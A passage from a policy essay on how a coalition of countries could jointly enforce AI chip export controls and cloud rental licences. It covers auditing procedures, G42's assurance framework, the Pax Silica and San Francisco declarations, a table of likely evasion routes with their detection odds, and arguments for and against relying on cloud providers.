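2. A different auditor repeats the check without seeing the first auditor's conclusion.
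3. A panel from three uninvolved countries decides whether the evidence confirms the finding, refutes it or leaves it unresolved.
4. Each member decides what penalty its own law allows.

Deliveries of new chips could stop during the dispute, but only for a fixed period, so that a competitor's government couldn't use an unproved allegation to keep the operator out of the market. Neither Malaysia nor the country that made the allegation would have a vote. Under a consensus rule like Wassenaar's, the accused company's government could block any finding against the company.

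Most inspections should be routine, because governments are reluctant to demand special ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another member at short notice, but no country did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Such a demand amounts to an accusation, but routine inspections can be chosen by lot so that they don't imply suspicion.

### What exists in 2026

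No coalition appears to have built a scheme like this, but G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates, has built part of one. It has announced plans to develop an "assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres. The chips would operate in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with access controls, staff screening, continuous logging and barriers between users. A "common operating picture" would continuously show where the chips were, who controlled them and what they were authorised to do. G42 also intends to track computing use cryptographically, down to individual tokens, and hopes that partner countries will copy the framework.

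These parts are at different stages. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) cites a State Department statement that the regulated environment was "already operational" by the spring, while G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture. G42 said only that it intended to build the token tracking.

The framework would give the American government much more information than an ordinary cloud provider supplies. It would be less convincing to a coalition, because G42 would be monitoring itself. The announcement provides for contact with regulators but doesn't mention auditors from other countries. The coalition would also need G42's records of how it allocates chips, because the remote access rule depends on how many chips a customer can use, and token counts measure only how much text a model processes.

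The United States may also be giving up some of its leverage. *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that a July measure opened the way for the Emirati government to obtain AI chips and other sensitive technology without a licence. Licences are a convenient way to require buyers to keep and share records. The United States still has its agreement with the UAE, which according to Bloomberg Law links continued access to chips with "demonstrable security compliance", but officials would have to decide what counts as compliance.

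The nearest thing to a supplier coalition for AI is Pax Silica, a group that the United States started in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, its members recognise the importance of cooperating on the enforcement of "our respective policies". This leaves each country in charge of its own enforcement, and the declaration does not provide for inspections or shared records.

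Ten countries went a little further in the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), they agreed on a common description of sensitive technology that includes software and knowledge as well as goods, and called for stronger enforcement of national policies. They also proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience. That group could negotiate a common log format. But the declaration creates no obligations comparable to a treaty's, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Any specific measures depend on later decisions.

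The list of signatories also has gaps. Neither Malaysia nor Thailand signed, although both have data centres that matter to the remote access rule. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which are central to making advanced chips, didn't sign either. Singapore did, but the next day BIS filed the rule that lists it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, so partners in the group evidently don't yet trust each other's controls.

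Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a related State Department proposal to spend up to $50 million on a platform, beginning in Panama, that would verify physical shipments cryptographically and compare manifests with customs declarations. Applications closed in August, and by mid-November the outlet had been unable to confirm that anyone had received the money. The platform could help catch smuggled servers but wouldn't record who was renting them.

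### Six breaches

The table covers the case where the full scheme is in operation, including the common identifiers, automatic matching and foreign auditors. The chances of detection are estimates based on judgement, because nobody has tested such a scheme.

| Breach | Likely evidence | Chance of detection | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company openly rents more than 12,000,000 TPP without a licence | The provider's report, the contract and the allocation log | High | Monthly reports of each customer's largest allocation |
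| A front company rents it | Payments, directors and administrators' accounts | Low to moderate | Matching these details between providers; help from banks |
| A company splits its work between providers | The same parent identifier and a combined total | High if both providers know the parent; low if they don't | A lower reporting threshold; matching more than the parent |
| A provider colludes with the customer | Chip sales lists, power readings and staff testimony | Low from the logs alone; moderate with spot checks | Rewards for whistleblowers; meters that the provider doesn't control |
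| The provider is outside the coalition | Chip sales, trade data and the customer's public statements | Low | More members; access to logs as a condition of buying chips |
| Somebody copies a weight file | The developer's storage and network logs; tests of a suspect model | Very low from rental records | Logging every read of the weights; a different watermark at each site |

The scheme works best against a customer that rents openly, such as INF Tech in Jakarta. But now that large rentals need a licence, a company that can't get one has more reason to use a front company or split its order. A coalition that judged its success by the number of open rentals it found might see that number fall while hidden rentals increased.

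Collusion can leave evidence outside the allocation log, such as the false customer name at Cadence. A coalition could reward and protect employees who reported such evidence, including those in a member country other than the one investigating. It would still struggle to protect any relatives they had in China.

When a provider is outside the coalition, members may know how many chips it bought but little about its customers. They could demand access to its logs before selling it more chips, but this works only if the provider wants to expand.

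The scheme would hardly help with copied weights. The German host in the earlier example rented out storage, perhaps for a few tens of dollars a month, and no AI chips. Even running the trillion-parameter model takes only about 16 H100s, which have enough memory for a terabyte of weights. Together they provide about 250,000 TPP, which is 2% of the licence threshold and 8% of the proposed reporting threshold. If the coalition lowered the reporting threshold enough to cover 16 chips, it would collect information about many ordinary businesses. It would do better to agree on how AI developers log access to their own weights.

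### Arguments for and against relying on providers

Lennart Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, see cloud providers as a natural checkpoint for AI regulation because developers need large amounts of computing power and many rent it from a fairly small number of companies. They describe four roles for providers, which are to secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. Providers already have much of the information they would need to check how customers use the chips. Heim and colleagues also consider international coordination essential.

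The argument is persuasive where the provider is honest and the customer is known. In those cases, a coalition could start with existing records at little cost. The argument for having providers enforce the rules is more doubtful. The Malaysian operator would lose rent by closing its tenant's account, so the coalition shouldn't leave that decision to the operator alone.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to gather evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's honesty. It covers agreements between rival states, where a government might help a company conceal a violation and falsified logs could pass every format check. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower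 programmes. Heim also co-authored this paper, and the two proposals are compatible, since provider records could be checked against the independent layers.

Combining checks on cloud records helps more when the checks are independent. Suppose three checks each miss half of all violations. If their errors are unrelated, together they miss one violation in eight. But if all three rely on the same false allocation log, together they still miss half. A power meter that the operator can't alter may therefore add more than another audit of the operator's paperwork.

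But many of these devices don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the devices need much more research. Avellar and Grunewald focus on what governments could do within about a year. They suggest running cheap remote checks of a chip's location continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. A coalition could similarly start with provider records everywhere and later add monitoring devices at the sites where collusion is most likely. If it waited for perfect devices, it would have no common evidence until then.

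Critics' first objection is about sovereignty. Malaysia might not want foreign auditors examining its companies' customers in order to enforce an American rule. Keeping the logs in Malaysia and using jointly accredited auditors would reduce this concern, but the United States would probably also have to let foreign auditors into its own data centres. A Malaysian operator could also reasonably object to needing a licence to serve a Chinese company that can apparently rent the same chips in Virginia without one.

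China's official Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), describes the Pax Silica signatories as "an exclusive small circle" that is politicising the AI supply chain. Export controls are meant to exclude somebody, so changing the format of the coalition's logs wouldn't answer this charge. The coalition can make the charge less persuasive to countries such as Malaysia by publishing the rules, applying them to its own members' companies and letting accused providers appeal.

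The privacy objection is partly about how governments might use the system later. Private matching can ensure that the coalition learns only about customers that exceed a threshold, but governments could later lower the threshold or use the matches in tax investigations and trade disputes. A law limiting the system's uses would help, as would dividing control among several countries so that no single government could change it. Customers would still have to trust the members not to expand it by agreement.

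Providers also worry about losing business to competitors with looser rules. A coalition would reduce this problem more than one country acting alone, because all its members would have to refuse the same unlicensed customers. If Malaysia and Thailand were both members, a customer that Malaysia turned away could not move to Thailand. However, each new member makes it more profitable for a country outside the coalition to accept those customers.

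Countries outside the coalition may not need its chips, and a cloud provider that can buy enough Chinese chips has little reason to open its logs in exchange for American ones. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate the EAR, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without the necessary licence. But BIS has no sales list for these chips, no manufacturer willing to identify them and no control over their supply.
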